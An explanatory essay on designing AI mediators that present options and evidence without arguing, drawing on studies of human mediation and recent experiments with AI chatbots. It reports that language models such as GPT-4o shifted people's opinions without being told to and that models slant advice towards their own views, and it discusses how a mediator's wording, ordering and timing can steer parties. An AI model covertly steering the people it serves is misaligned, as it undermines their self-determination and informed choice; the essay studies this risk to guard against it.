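# AI mediators that present options and evidence but do not argue

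## What a mediator does, and which of its channels can be closed

A mediator is a third party that helps others reach an agreement but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot impose one. Couples use mediators when they divorce, employers use them to settle disputes at work, and many countries require the parties to a lawsuit to try mediation before they go to court. *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, 2005), an American code of practice, bases mediation on party self-determination, which means that each side makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome".

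AI systems can now do parts of this job, such as interviewing people, summarising a quarrel, drafting a compromise and predicting who will accept it. A system could use the same skills to push people towards an outcome its owner chose, so one proposed safeguard is to limit the kinds of output the mediator may produce. A restricted mediator may, for example, ask questions, map the parties' positions, offer options or cite evidence, but advocacy, which means giving reasons meant to move a party towards a particular outcome, is not allowed.

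### What a mediator contributes

Suppose two neighbouring towns, Alder and Birch, share a reservoir that no longer fills every year. Alder wants more water for its orchards, and Birch, which has doubled in size, wants more for its households. Each council demands 60 per cent of the water.

A mediator would start by hearing each side, often separately. For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Seventeen used open-ended questions, and 13 held caucuses, which are private sessions with one side at a time. A stated demand can hide the real grievance. One interviewee, Caleb, gave the example of a person who asks for the temperature to go down but may be upset about an uncle who died of pneumonia three years earlier.

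The mediator may discover a possible trade from what it hears. In a parable from mediation textbooks, two people fight over an orange until somebody asks why they want it and learns that one needs the pulp and the other the rind. Similarly, if Alder needs most of its water in May and Birch in August, dividing the water by month would suit both towns better than any division by percentage.

Mediators also carry messages between parties who will not share a room. This gives them knowledge that neither side has, but the Model Standards forbid them to pass on what a party said in private without that party's consent. Many then draft the agreement, as 11 of the 21 interviewees did. One of them, Ivy, said this took up to seven hours in a complex case.

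Some mediators also press for agreement. Eleven of the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed checked the parties' expectations against reality, for instance by asking in private whether a party could pay the sum under discussion, and six made recommendations. Stephen recalled a divorce in which the husband "wanted the wife on the street", and worked on the husband until the couple had fair terms. Sophie, who also mediates divorces, regards pushing for agreement as overstepping. Both face a problem the researchers call "steering without agency". A mediator cannot order anybody to do anything, so any steering has to work through trust, communication and persuasion.

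### Facilitating and evaluating

Mediators have argued for decades about how hard a mediator may press the parties. A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and leaves the solution to the parties. An evaluative mediator also gives an opinion on the merits, typically on what a court would decide. A facilitator might ask Birch how it would cope if a lawsuit took four years, while an evaluator would tell Birch that a judge would probably award it 40 per cent.

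The vocabulary comes largely from a grid of mediator styles that the law professor Leonard Riskin published in the 1990s. *Mapping Mediation* (1998), a reply to the grid, accepted that mixing the two styles can be useful but argued against calling a neutral's evaluation "mediation". Riskin offered a new version of the grid in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). The Wolters Kluwer blog post *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* calls the facilitative and evaluative models very misleading but concedes that many mediators, trainers and teachers still use them. Among the 21 interviewees, those who handled business disputes and small claims tended to be more directive, while those who handled divorces and workplace disputes mostly facilitated.

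Banning a mediator from advocacy in effect orders it to facilitate, and there is an old objection to relying much on such an order. James Coben, a law professor and mediator, argued in 2000 that mediators of every style routinely manipulate the parties. His essay opens *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a set of readings that the ADR Department of a New York federal court (EDNY) and Columbia Law School compiled for an ethics colloquium. A mediator may restate a demand for $100,000 as a request for "substantial compensation", let an awkward silence run until somebody offers an idea, overstate progress early in the day, and overstate the danger of deadlock near the end. Coben also takes from a standard treatise a longer list of techniques, most of which require no argument, such as controlling the agenda, deadlines, seating, who attends, and how the mediator packages information, and encouraging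 doubt.

### Why restrict an AI mediator

To mediate between Alder and Birch, a system needs a model of what each council believes and what it would accept. A persuader needs the same model. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to draft statements of common ground, makes that model explicit. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that one component reads each participant's written opinion and predicts how that participant would rank every candidate statement. The Habermas Machine uses these predictions to find a statement that the group will endorse, but another system could use them to find the wording most likely to persuade a reluctant party to accept an outcome that somebody else had chosen. Current models already out-persuade human experts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that any interaction that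 builds rapport, such as one-to-one coaching, increases the risk of manipulation.

Commercial pressure could give a vendor a motive to bias its mediator. Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest that a vendor who charges per agreement may end up with a system that closes cases fast and favours whichever party can decide quickly. A human mediator's bias affects only that mediator's cases, while one AI model might mediate thousands of disputes with the same bias.

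Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which the research organisation published in 2026, gives a good idea of what there would be to restrict. One sketch, "fast facilitation", is for groups of three to 300 people. The system

- gathers written background on the decision and talks briefly and privately with each participant;
- builds a map of the considerations and of the points of agreement and disagreement, adding research of its own where relevant;
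- works out which people are most likely to have input that changes the picture;
- circulates a summary for comment, then proposes consensus statements or next steps and revises them until they have broad backing.

In a second sketch, "automated negotiation", each party has an AI delegate that learns its preferences and bargains on its behalf. The delegates communicate through a neutral mediating system, which receives private information from both sides without leaking it, searches for deals everyone would think well of, and proposes them. Alder's delegate could tell the mediator the least water the orchards can survive on, and Birch would see only the resulting proposal. Forethought considers fast facilitation fairly feasible with present technology, but finds that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist.

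Forethought most stresses misuse by the people who coordinate, such as companies that fix prices or a small group that plots a coup. The mediator's own influence on the result is a separate concern, and these designs leave room for it at nearly every step. To ease worries about handing decisions to AI, Forethought also suggests beginning with a tool that only prepares meetings, by drawing up an agenda and the considerations that need live discussion. Such a tool would count as a restricted mediator, but it would still control the agenda, which is the first lever on the list that Coben quotes.

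### The channels, and what would narrow them

An influence channel is any feature of the mediator's output that can change what a party believes or chooses. The table lists seven, each with an example from the water dispute and a design rule that would close or narrow the channel.

| Channel | Example | Rule that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The mediator tells Birch that courts usually favour the older user. | Show only material that the parties supplied. |
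| Selection | It lists four possible deals and omits a new pipeline. | Show every option that any party proposes. |
| Order | It puts an equal split at the top of the list. | Shuffle the list for each reader. |
| Wording | It calls Alder's new share a "cut" when "2015 level" would be just as accurate. | Use the parties' own words or fixed templates. |
| Tone | It greets Birch's offer warmly and Alder's flatly. | Remove free conversation. |
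| Tailoring | It stresses cost to one mayor and fairness to the other. | Send everyone the same text. |
| Timing | It reports a setback an hour before the councils vote. | Publish on a fixed schedule. |

A ban on advocacy mainly affects the first row, and only part of it, since a mediator can supply facts and proposals without arguing for them. A mediator's residual influence is the influence it keeps over the outcome after a restriction takes effect. Designers could reduce it further by adopting more of the rules in the right-hand column, but each rule has a drawback. A list of all 40 proposals may be too long for anyone to use. Requiring identical messages to both towns would end private sessions, where a party often admits what it can accept.

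A software mediator lacks a few of a human mediator's means of influence, such as the seating plan and the skipped lunch. It still controls who takes part if it decides whom to consult, as it does in the fast-facilitation sketch.

### Five restricted designs

The main restricted designs differ in how much the mediator adds to what the parties bring. A mediator that may only ask questions adds the least, because the parties supply all the answers, but its questions still direct their attention. If it asks Birch what a lawsuit would cost and never asks Alder, Birch will probably enter negotiations more anxious to settle.

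A **position map** shows who agrees with whom on which statements. With tools such as Pol.is and Remesh, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software then groups people who vote alike and highlights the points that unite or divide them. Residents of Alder and Birch might learn that majorities in both towns would accept a ban on watering lawns. The mediator contributes the grouping and the layout. Tessler and colleagues think these tools lose something valuable because they have little capacity to process the reasoning behind the statements and votes.

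A mediator that writes **drafted statements** may only put into words what the participants have already told it, but it chooses the wording and which drafts to write. Tessler and colleagues observe that voters may feel poorly represented by the candidates on offer even when the votes are counted fairly.

An **option display** sets out possible deals and may show how each party would fare under them. One of Garcia Ayala and colleagues' fictional designs is a screen that tracks every issue in a business dispute, shows where each side stands and suggests a point that both might accept. They warn that the screen would plot a lawyer's extreme, bad-faith demand as a position like any other, making the gap between the parties look wider than it is. It could also present a quick cash settlement preferred by one side's lawyer as the best result for the whole group. Lina, one of their interviewees,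 had seen a milder version of the problem in practice. After an AI system suggested a settlement figure, the parties kept measuring other offers against it, and progress stalled.

**Cited evidence** comes last because the mediator brings in material that neither party supplied, such as rainfall records or past judgments, and has an enormous stock to choose from. Some mediators want this. Ella imagined a decision tree showing a party that it has only a 20 per cent chance of winning at a given stage, and Sophie hoped that AI could give odds that a human mediator feels unable to state. Such a forecast contains no plea to settle, but it might move Birch's council further than any plea would. To limit the mediator's choice of facts, designers could confine it to a balanced set of sources that people have vetted in advance, which Tessler and colleagues mention as one way to build an AI "expert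 on tap".

### Restriction by instruction and by interface

A designer can impose any of these limits in two ways. The first, restriction by instruction, is to tell the model not to argue and rely on it to comply. This takes little work and preserves free conversation, along with any warmth and quick understanding that brings. But the safeguard then depends on how the model interprets the rule. A model told not to argue might still ask, "Have you thought about what Birch's children will drink?", which most of Alder's councillors would hear as an argument.

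Restriction by interface means building the system so that only permitted kinds of output can reach the parties. The two councils might approve a bank of 50 questions and limit the model to choosing from it, or they might see a chart that a published formula computes from the votes. Nothing else the model generates can reach the councillors. This is a much firmer guarantee, but it limits only the kind of output, so a model that decides which of the 50 questions comes next can still steer. A filter, in which a second program reads each message and blocks those that argue, falls in between, since the filter can misjudge a message too.

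Real systems can mix the two. The Habermas Machine writes free text, but a fixed voting rule selects among its drafts. Tessler and colleagues value that rule as a transparent way to control how much weight each viewpoint gets. Garcia Ayala and colleagues came to prefer narrower tools than they first sketched. They suggest replacing a screen that plays down hostile voices with one that answers specific "what if" questions, such as what happens if one party rejects the terms. They have not tested either version with mediators.

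### What survives, and what remains

Every design should be judged on how useful the mediator remains under the restriction and how much influence it still has on the outcome. A useful mediator still helps the parties reach agreements that they find fair and worth keeping. A demanding way to measure influence would be to build two mediators under the same restriction, one to favour Alder and the other to favour Birch, and see how far apart the resulting agreements are. Since a mediator that showed the parties nothing would have no influence and no use, tighter restrictions will probably reduce both.

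Not all influence is objectionable. As a working distinction, persuasion offers people reasons or information that they can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example through deceit, pressure or a known weakness. The line between the two is disputed. Coben uses a dictionary definition of manipulation, control by "artful, unfair, or insidious means", and applies it to everyday techniques such as reframing and strategic empathy, because the parties often do not know that a mediator is using them. Mediators defend the same techniques as ways to foster self-determination. The Model Standards forbid a mediator to knowingly misrepresent a material fact. That rule covers an invented demand, but it does not clearly cover a well-timed silence or a true fact chosen for its effect. Disclosure would not settle the matter either, because, as Coben notes, a party who recognises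 a technique may still respond to it.

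## Human mediators who draw out solutions instead of pressing for them

Some human mediators argue for particular outcomes and others avoid it, so comparing their cases gives a first idea of what a mediator loses by not arguing. For a long time few researchers could make this comparison, because most studies recorded only whether a case settled and what the parties thought of the process. But in a study that the Maryland courts commissioned, researchers sat in on about 250 real cases, recorded what the mediators did as it happened, and followed the cases for a year.

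### The Maryland studies

The results appear in two reports, the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016) and its companion, *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016). Lorig Charkoudian, who ran Community Mediation Maryland, designed both studies and analysed the data.

The first study covers about 135 disputes over custody and visiting rights, with 270 participants. Maryland sends every contested case of this kind to mediation unless there has been abuse, and in the three counties studied, the parents' lawyers do not attend the sessions. The second study covers 116 District Court cases, with 269 participants. These were mostly small claims and landlord-tenant disputes, and the parties accepted an offer of mediation or a similar settlement conference on the day of their trial.

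In each session one observer coded the mediator's behaviour while another coded the parties'. The code book was fairly fine-grained. For example, it separated an open question about a party's view from a "suggestion question", which steers the party towards a particular solution. Charkoudian then worked out what share of the mediator's activity each behaviour made up, and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which behaviours tend to occur together. Four groups emerged, which the water dispute between Alder and Birch can illustrate:

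- **Reflecting** means giving people back the feelings and interests they have expressed: "You're afraid the orchards won't last until August."
- **Eliciting** means asking the parties for solutions, summarising their ideas and asking how each would work: "How would you share the water in a dry year?"
- **Offering**, or telling, means giving opinions, proposing solutions or assessing the legal position: "I would split it by month."
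- **Directing** combines setting rules of conduct, explaining one side's position to the other, and supporting one side: "Let Alder finish. They have a point."

The groups consist of behaviours, and a single mediator could use all of them in one session. Directing was a group only in the custody study.

Participants answered the same questions about their attitudes just before and just after the session. Researchers telephoned them some months later, and searched the court records for new filings over the following 12 months.

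### What went with agreement

In the custody study, 48 per cent of cases reached full agreement in mediation and 12 per cent reached partial agreement. In the District Court, 49 per cent reached agreement. A positive regression coefficient in the table means that more of a behaviour went with more agreement. The regressions control for the parties' attitudes beforehand, their conduct in the room, whether anyone had called the police, and other features of the case.

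| Strategy | Agreement, custody | Agreement, District Court | Court filings in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting | +1.65 | +1.21 | Fewer enforcement actions in the District Court |
| Reflecting | −0.80 | +0.39 (not significant) | No clear link |
| Offering | +0.26 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) | No clear link |
| Directing | −0.11 (not significant) | No such group | More adversarial motions in custody cases |

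If the coefficients are read in the usual way, a one-point rise in a case's eliciting score was associated with about five times the odds of agreement in custody cases and more than three times the odds in the District Court. A one-point rise in the reflecting score was associated with less than half the odds of agreement in custody cases. Shack (2016) wrote in *Maryland Research Offers Insight into What Works* that reflecting lowered the chance of settlement in both settings, but the District Court estimate is slightly positive and too uncertain to support any conclusion.

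Charkoudian suggests that reflecting was associated with fewer custody agreements because it includes no step for proposing solutions. Parents can understand each other without having a plan for the school holidays. When mediators combined reflecting with eliciting, the estimated effect on agreement was positive again, though weaker than for eliciting alone. The lower number of agreements may also matter less than it seems, because 83 per cent of the 127 custody cases with a known result ended in a full consent order (a court order recording what the parties agreed), and reflecting made no significant difference to the chance of getting one.

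In the custody study, reflecting had the better results for relations between the parents. After sessions with more reflecting, parents were less inclined to dismiss each other's point of view, and they wrote agreements that fitted their own family more closely. About seven months later, they also reported a greater ability to talk to each other and work as a team. No other group of behaviours was significantly linked to those later attitudes. In the District Court, eliciting had the more lasting results. People whose mediators had done more eliciting were more likely to say several months later that they had changed their approach to conflict. Their cases were also less likely to return for enforcement, with the odds falling to roughly a third for each one-point rise in the eliciting score.

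In either study, whether mediators offered opinions and solutions made no significant difference to whether the parties reached agreement. District Court participants who had heard more of them were less satisfied with the outcome when the researchers telephoned, and less likely to think it was working. In custody cases, participants whose mediators were more directive tended to rate them as less respectful and less impartial. These cases also tended to have more adversarial motions in the following year, such as attempts to have the other parent held in contempt.

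These findings are encouraging for a mediator that isn't allowed to argue, because eliciting was the only group of techniques associated with more agreement in both studies, and it requires no advocacy.

More time in private sessions, or caucuses, was mostly linked to worse results. Custody participants who spent more of their time in caucus thought better of the mediator, but they became more hopeless about the dispute and less confident that they could work with the other parent. In the District Court, participants who spent more time in caucus were more likely to complain that the mediator had applied pressure and controlled the outcome, and their cases had more enforcement actions later. Neither study found a significant link between caucus time and agreement. These findings weaken the objection that sending everyone the same messages would end private sessions. However, caucuses took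 up only 2 per cent of the average participant's time in the custody study and 8 per cent in the District Court. Shack adds that the researchers did not compare what mediators did in caucus with what they did in joint sessions, so the problem may be how mediators used caucuses.

### Why these are associations

Neither study can show that eliciting caused the agreements. All eligible custody cases in Maryland go to mediation, so there was no unmediated group for comparison, and the researchers judged it unethical to create one. A more serious problem for comparing styles is that nobody assigned the mediators' behaviours at random. A mediator will naturally ask parents for solutions when they are close to a deal, but may spend the whole session on their feelings when they are furious. The regressions adjust for some of these differences, but not for everything a mediator notices.

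The eliciting score is also partly circular. Summarising solutions counts most heavily towards it, and the custody study's code book includes under that heading summarising the agreements participants have made and handing them the written document. A case that settles will therefore tend to get a higher eliciting score because it has settled. The reflecting score may have the reverse problem. Each behaviour is measured as a share of the whole, so time spent writing up a deal lowers the share of everything else, and sessions that never reach that stage will appear to contain more reflecting. The District Court study uses the same definition, but its finding on enforcement actions is less affected because those actions came later and the regression controls for whether the parties had agreed.

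The directing result is based on little actual directing. Supporting one side made up less than 0.5% of what the average custody mediator did, and setting rules and explaining one side to the other made up about 1% each. Charkoudian's factor analysis also included mediators' descriptions of their own style. The label "evaluative" counts almost as much towards the directing score as taking sides does, yet only four of the 270 participants had mediators who described themselves that way. Because the score combines advocacy with rule-setting and explanation, we cannot tell from it which of the three sent parents back to court, and a mediator barred from advocacy could still do the other two.

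Both samples were small for the number of variables the researchers controlled for. The regression for agreement has 24 variables and 116 cases in the custody study, and 21 variables and 99 cases in the District Court study. Estimates from such models can shift substantially when a few cases change, and a real effect of offering could easily have gone undetected. The follow-up calls reached fewer than half of the original participants in each study. The observers did not judge quality, so a clumsy or inaccurate reflection counted the same as a perceptive one.

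### Mixed results elsewhere

The American Bar Association's *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017) reviewed 47 studies. They span four decades and cover divorces, labour disputes, civil lawsuits, neighbourhood quarrels and a few simulations. Wissler sorted the mediators' behaviour into seven categories and found that none had a uniform effect on settlement or on what the parties thought. For many combinations of behaviour and outcome, at least half the studies found no effect.

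Studies differ on whether pressing the parties helps them settle. In labour disputes, aggressive mediators resolved a greater share of the issues. In small claims, settlement was unrelated to how much pressure the parties felt. In one study of community mediation, more pressure went with fewer settlements, but the researchers thought stubborn parties had caused both. Hardly any studies found that pressure improved the parties' opinion of the mediator or their relations with each other.

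Two overlapping studies of civil lawsuits give the clearest reason to worry about restricting what a mediator may say. Mediators who set out the strengths and weaknesses of both cases and gave their opinions settled the most disputes. Those who pushed the parties hard came second, and those who stayed neutral, neither evaluating the case nor trying to change anybody's position, came last. Wissler found more generally that recommendations and evaluations either raised settlement rates or made no difference to them, and that lawyers tended to like such input where they had any view of it. A ban on these opinions might therefore do more harm in a commercial lawsuit, where the parties want to know what a court would award, than in a custody case. The neutral mediators were not necessarily drawing out solutions, though, because their style was defined mainly by what they avoided doing.

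Eliciting had some of the best results in the review. It generally increased settlement, and no study reported a negative effect on settlement or on the parties' perceptions. But few studies had examined it, and the review appears to include the Maryland studies among them, since it discusses consent orders and how closely agreements fit a particular family. Its findings on eliciting are therefore only partly independent of Charkoudian's.

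A smaller finding is that private meetings before the mediation helped when the mediator used them to build trust, but had no effect or did harm when the mediator used them to win acceptance for a proposal. This fits quite well with the case for keeping AI mediators from arguing.

### Mediators with carrots and sticks

People disagree about pressing partly because the word covers so much. In a small-claims case, it might mean telling a tenant to be realistic. One of the studies Wissler reviewed covers international disputes, and its "directive" strategies include promising resources and threatening to withdraw. Such promises and threats change what the parties stand to gain or lose, which argument alone cannot do.

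Scholars of international relations often call this manipulation, by which they mean the open use of rewards and threats, not deception. In the water dispute, a regional government would be manipulating in this sense if it told both councils that it would pay for a new pipeline once they both signed and cut their grants if they refused. Coben's "manipulation", by contrast, covers techniques that work partly because the parties don't notice them.

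*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation in international crises between 1918 and 2001. Facilitation keeps the parties talking and supplies information, formulation adds the mediator's own proposals, and manipulation adds leverage. Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties reached a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped the crisis to subside. Facilitation did the most to bring about a lasting reduction in tension. Formulation was not the most effective style on any of the three measures, and the researchers advise mediators to use a balance of styles.

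Like the Maryland results, these are associations. Powerful states choose which crises to mediate and may pick those where their money or threats are likely to work, which would make leverage look more effective than it is.

The historical results may be split because leverage gives the parties a reason to sign that has little to do with their quarrel. If the regional government stops paying for the pipeline, Alder and Birch lose that reason and still have their original dispute. A settlement they worked out themselves depends less on anyone else's continued interest. The custody study offers a loose parallel, since reflecting was associated with fewer agreements but better relations months later. Designers who judge a mediator by its settlement rate alone would miss such benefits.

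The advantage of manipulation is mostly irrelevant to an AI mediator. A ban on arguing removes no such leverage, because the software had no aid to promise or grants to cut. Any leverage would belong to whoever runs it. A platform that could suspend the accounts of people who refused to settle would be a manipulative mediator in the diplomatic sense, even if its messages were neutral. Restricting what the model may write would not remove that power.

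### Stated style and actual behaviour

Mediators commonly tell clients what style they practise. Harmon-Darrow and Charkoudian (2021), in *Mediator approach and mediator behavior*, compared the approach each mediator claimed (facilitative, inclusive or transformative) with the behaviours that observers recorded in 149 District Court cases and 156 custody cases from Maryland. The stated approach did not fully predict what mediators did, and its accuracy varied by approach and by behaviour.

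A court that wanted less advocacy could not reliably get it by hiring only mediators who call themselves facilitative. Nor could a company reliably get it by describing its AI mediator as a neutral facilitator, or by just putting the word "facilitative" in the model's instructions. A label gives some information about behaviour, and an instruction probably gives more because the model receives it, but the only way to find out whether a mediator argues is to look at what it does.

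Using the Maryland code books as a model, an auditor could take a sample of an AI mediator's messages, count the open questions, suggestion questions, opinions and statements of support for one side, and publish the proportions. This would take far less work than it did in Maryland, where two people had to attend every session, because software can keep a complete transcript. Some remarks would still be hard to classify. For example, "Have you thought about dividing the water by month?" is grammatically a question but would count as a suggestion under the code book. Charkoudian's observers trained until they reached at least 80 per cent agreement on the share of each behaviour, which is respectable for this kind of work but leaves room for dispute about individual remarks.

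### How far this carries over to AI

The Maryland results come from in-person mediation by humans, and some of the benefit may depend on that. In the District Court study, participants were more likely to report that the two sides had listened and understood each other when at least one mediator shared their race. Charkoudian thinks this reflects the many cases in which African American participants had white mediators. The finding suggests that the effect of a question depends partly on who asks it. None of the 47 studies in Wissler's review involved mediation by telephone, online or by software.

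The evidence from human mediators may also understate both the drawbacks of restricting AI mediators and the need to do so. The average District Court session lasted 53 minutes, and a solution that a mediator thinks of in that time may be no better than the parties' own. An AI system could search thousands of possible water schedules before suggesting one. Its suggestions might therefore be worth much more than those of the Maryland mediators, and a ban on them would take away more. Allowing an AI mediator to argue for a solution is also more dangerous, given how persuasive current models are.

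AI makes the question easier to study in one respect. Wissler explains that a clean experiment would change one behaviour and keep the rest of the session the same, but doubts that human mediators could follow a script whatever the parties did and still mediate sensibly. A language model can follow a detailed protocol much more consistently while still responding to what people write. Researchers could randomly assign similar disputes to a version that only elicits solutions or one that also recommends them, then compare the agreements and check a year later whether they lasted.

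Such an experiment should also record which side the agreements favoured, which the Maryland studies did not attempt. They did ask people whether the mediator had controlled the outcome, and in the District Court people felt this less when mediators did more eliciting. But a mediator can steer the outcome without anyone feeling it. Suppose the mediator for Alder and Birch keeps asking Birch how Alder's plan might work and never asks Alder about Birch's. Alder's plan would probably become the basis of the deal, and an observer using the Maryland code book would record all of those questions as eliciting.

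## Questions only: an AI that may not argue or supply facts

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT tested something close to a mediator that only asks questions. They analysed discussions of disputed policies among 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Before the discussions, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that helped them examine their own view. The chatbot took no part in the group discussion, and the groups did not have to agree on anything, so it did only one part of a mediator's job, the private conversation with each side.

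### What the chatbot could say

The chatbot, called the AI Reflector, was Google's open model Gemma 4 with a long set of instructions. Its job was to help people state their view and their main reason for it, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and understand how an opponent might reason. It was not allowed to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise anyone's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. Each reply had to be two or three sentences long. If someone asked for a fact, it had to suggest that they look it up and report back.

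These rules were looser than "questions only". The chatbot could point out an assumption, introduce one competing consideration of its own, suggest a specific search and, in the last two minutes, summarise the person's view. It also had each person's initial level of agreement with the policy, so it could tailor its questions. Only the chatbot's instructions imposed these rules, though most participants later agreed that it had stayed neutral.

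### Three ways to prepare for a discussion

Participants first read a short, neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, letting police use live facial recognition in public, or requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) to work, study or volunteer. They then rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7.

They were randomly assigned to spend the next seven minutes talking to the chatbot, writing answers alone to three questions that covered the same topics, or watching an irrelevant video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes with two people from the same condition, and gave a final rating. In 303 of the 391 groups, members had started on opposite sides.

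### How a model scored the discussions

The main outcome was the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists devised to code parliamentary debates. It scores a message on seven dimensions: engagement with other speakers, how fully the reasons support the claim, whether those reasons appeal to the common good, respect for the groups affected, respect for other people's proposals, respect for counterarguments, and attempts to find common ground. A bare "I'm against it" gets zero for justification, while a message with two complete lines of reasoning gets three. A group's score is the average of the total scores of its relevant messages.

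Gemma 4 also scored the messages. This is a concern because people who have just spent seven minutes with Gemma may pick up its way of framing a trade-off, and Gemma may then score that framing highly. To check the scores, Li and colleagues had another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore every message, and its group scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.88. They also asked three people to rate each of 108 sampled messages. On the 89 that both the human raters and Gemma judged relevant, the total scores correlated at 0.70, though the correlation for respect towards groups was close to zero.

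In the checks, different scorers broadly agreed on which messages were better. But Li and colleagues did not recalculate the chatbot's advantage using Gemini's scores or the human scores, so some bias in the chatbot's favour could remain.

### Better discussions where people disagreed

Groups that had talked to the chatbot held better discussions than groups that had watched the video, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.31. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.31 is fairly small and means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The chatbot's advantage over solitary writing was 0.27, and writing was not measurably better than the video.

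The chatbot's advantage over the video rose to 0.38 in groups that disagreed, the kind a mediator would face. Groups whose members began on the same side showed no clear benefit, but there were only 88 of them, too few to rule out an effect of similar size.

Just after the conversation, chatbot users also reported a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons than people in either other condition, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the end of the discussion. Solitary writing left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. This fits the theory that people who reason alone mostly look for support for what they already believe.

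A chatbot that may not argue can therefore still prepare people for a difficult conversation, but it is less clear whether it would help them settle a dispute. In the Maryland courts, the questions associated with agreement asked the parties for solutions, whereas the Reflector asked participants about their reasons. The gap between the two most distant members of a group narrowed during the discussion by an average of 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. However, Li and colleagues tested only whether each gap had narrowed, not whether it narrowed more in one condition than in another.

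A ban on arguing may also give up some immediate effects on attitudes. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026), by Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 527 Americans. Some defended their own view while an AI argued the other side, and others argued against their own view. Those who debated the AI immediately shifted their stances further towards the opposing view (d = 0.20), and their coldness towards opponents fell more (d = 0.21). The Reflector asks people to imagine an opponent's reasoning, which resembles the harder task of arguing against their own view. That task may have slower benefits, because people who did it showed a small rise in empathy over the following two weeks, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

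### When people changed their minds

The table shows how far people's ratings moved on the seven-point scale, ignoring direction.

| | Chatbot | Solitary writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
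| Average movement from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

People who talked to the chatbot were more likely to change their rating than people who answered similar questions alone, so the chatbot clearly had some influence. But ratings in the other two conditions changed more during the group discussion, and by the end the total change was about equal across conditions. Li and colleagues infer that the chatbot "does not systematically steer or over-influence participants", but warn that even a carefully designed neutral AI could subtly steer people.

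The early movement was not obviously a bad thing, since a rating scale doesn't show why someone's rating shifted. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* that a shift may reflect real reconsideration, but also social influence, fatigue or deference to a conversation partner that seems authoritative.

### Why equal movement does not rule out steering

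The size of a movement doesn't show its direction. Suppose ten of Birch's councillors each move one point towards Alder's plan after talking to a chatbot, while ten others who never used it move one point each, five towards the plan and five away. The average size of the movement is the same in both groups, but only in the first did everyone move towards the plan.

Li and colleagues' data on direction are therefore better evidence. On average, people moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement and hardly moved on broadcasting, and the direction did not differ between conditions. The chatbot also did not make people's views measurably more or less extreme than the video did. These results suggest that the chatbot did not strongly push people towards one side or towards the middle. But the averages would not show whether it led some people towards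 a policy and others away from it, because the two effects would cancel out.

The final rating also comes after a ten-minute discussion with two other people, who may have weakened or spread the chatbot's effect. In a real mediation, Birch might make its first offer right after the private session, before any such discussion. The extra movement at that stage would then matter, even if a longer conversation would eventually have produced as much.

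The timing of a change also doesn't establish its cause. One participant favoured the Medicaid requirement and remarked that health was the greatest source of wealth. The chatbot asked how to reconcile the principle that people should contribute in return for assistance with the fact that they may need to be healthy to work. The participant called the problem "somewhat circular" but kept the same rating. In the group, the participant said the policy might unfairly hurt people too ill to work, and afterwards lowered the rating by a point. In the figures, this counts as movement during the discussion, although the chatbot's question had already raised the objection, which the other two members then heard from the participant.

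Finally, nobody had given the Reflector an outcome to pursue, so the experiment cannot show what a mediator with a goal could do under the same rules. Even without a goal, a model may lean towards one side. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that language models slant their advice towards their own opinions, most strongly on moral questions and least on public policy. Li and colleagues used policy questions, so theirs was a fairly easy test, and a quarrel over who should care for an elderly parent might be harder.

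An older model, GPT-4o, shifted opinions without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people either talked aloud with it about feminism or only recorded their own views. Without an assigned stance, the model still moved people 0.37 points on an 11-point scale towards thinking that feminism had not gone far enough, compared with those who only recorded their views. It introduced new facts or examples in 73 per cent of those conversations, so its questions were not solely responsible. The Reflector's stricter rules may have prevented a similar effect, but the two experiments also used different models and topics. People rated GPT-4o as about equally persuasive whether it had no stance or argued for either side, although the actual shifts differed considerably. This is a reason not to rely on the Reflector's good ratings for neutrality.

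### How a question can lead

An early experiment with AI-written questions shows how a question can carry a judgement. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One system explained its verdict, while another turned the relevant information into a question. People spotted more of the flawed statements when they got questions, even though the explaining system was always correct. According to MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people keener to check other sources. This supports having a mediator ask questions, but the system in the experiment built its questions around the right answer, and a system with a wrong or partisan answer could do the same.

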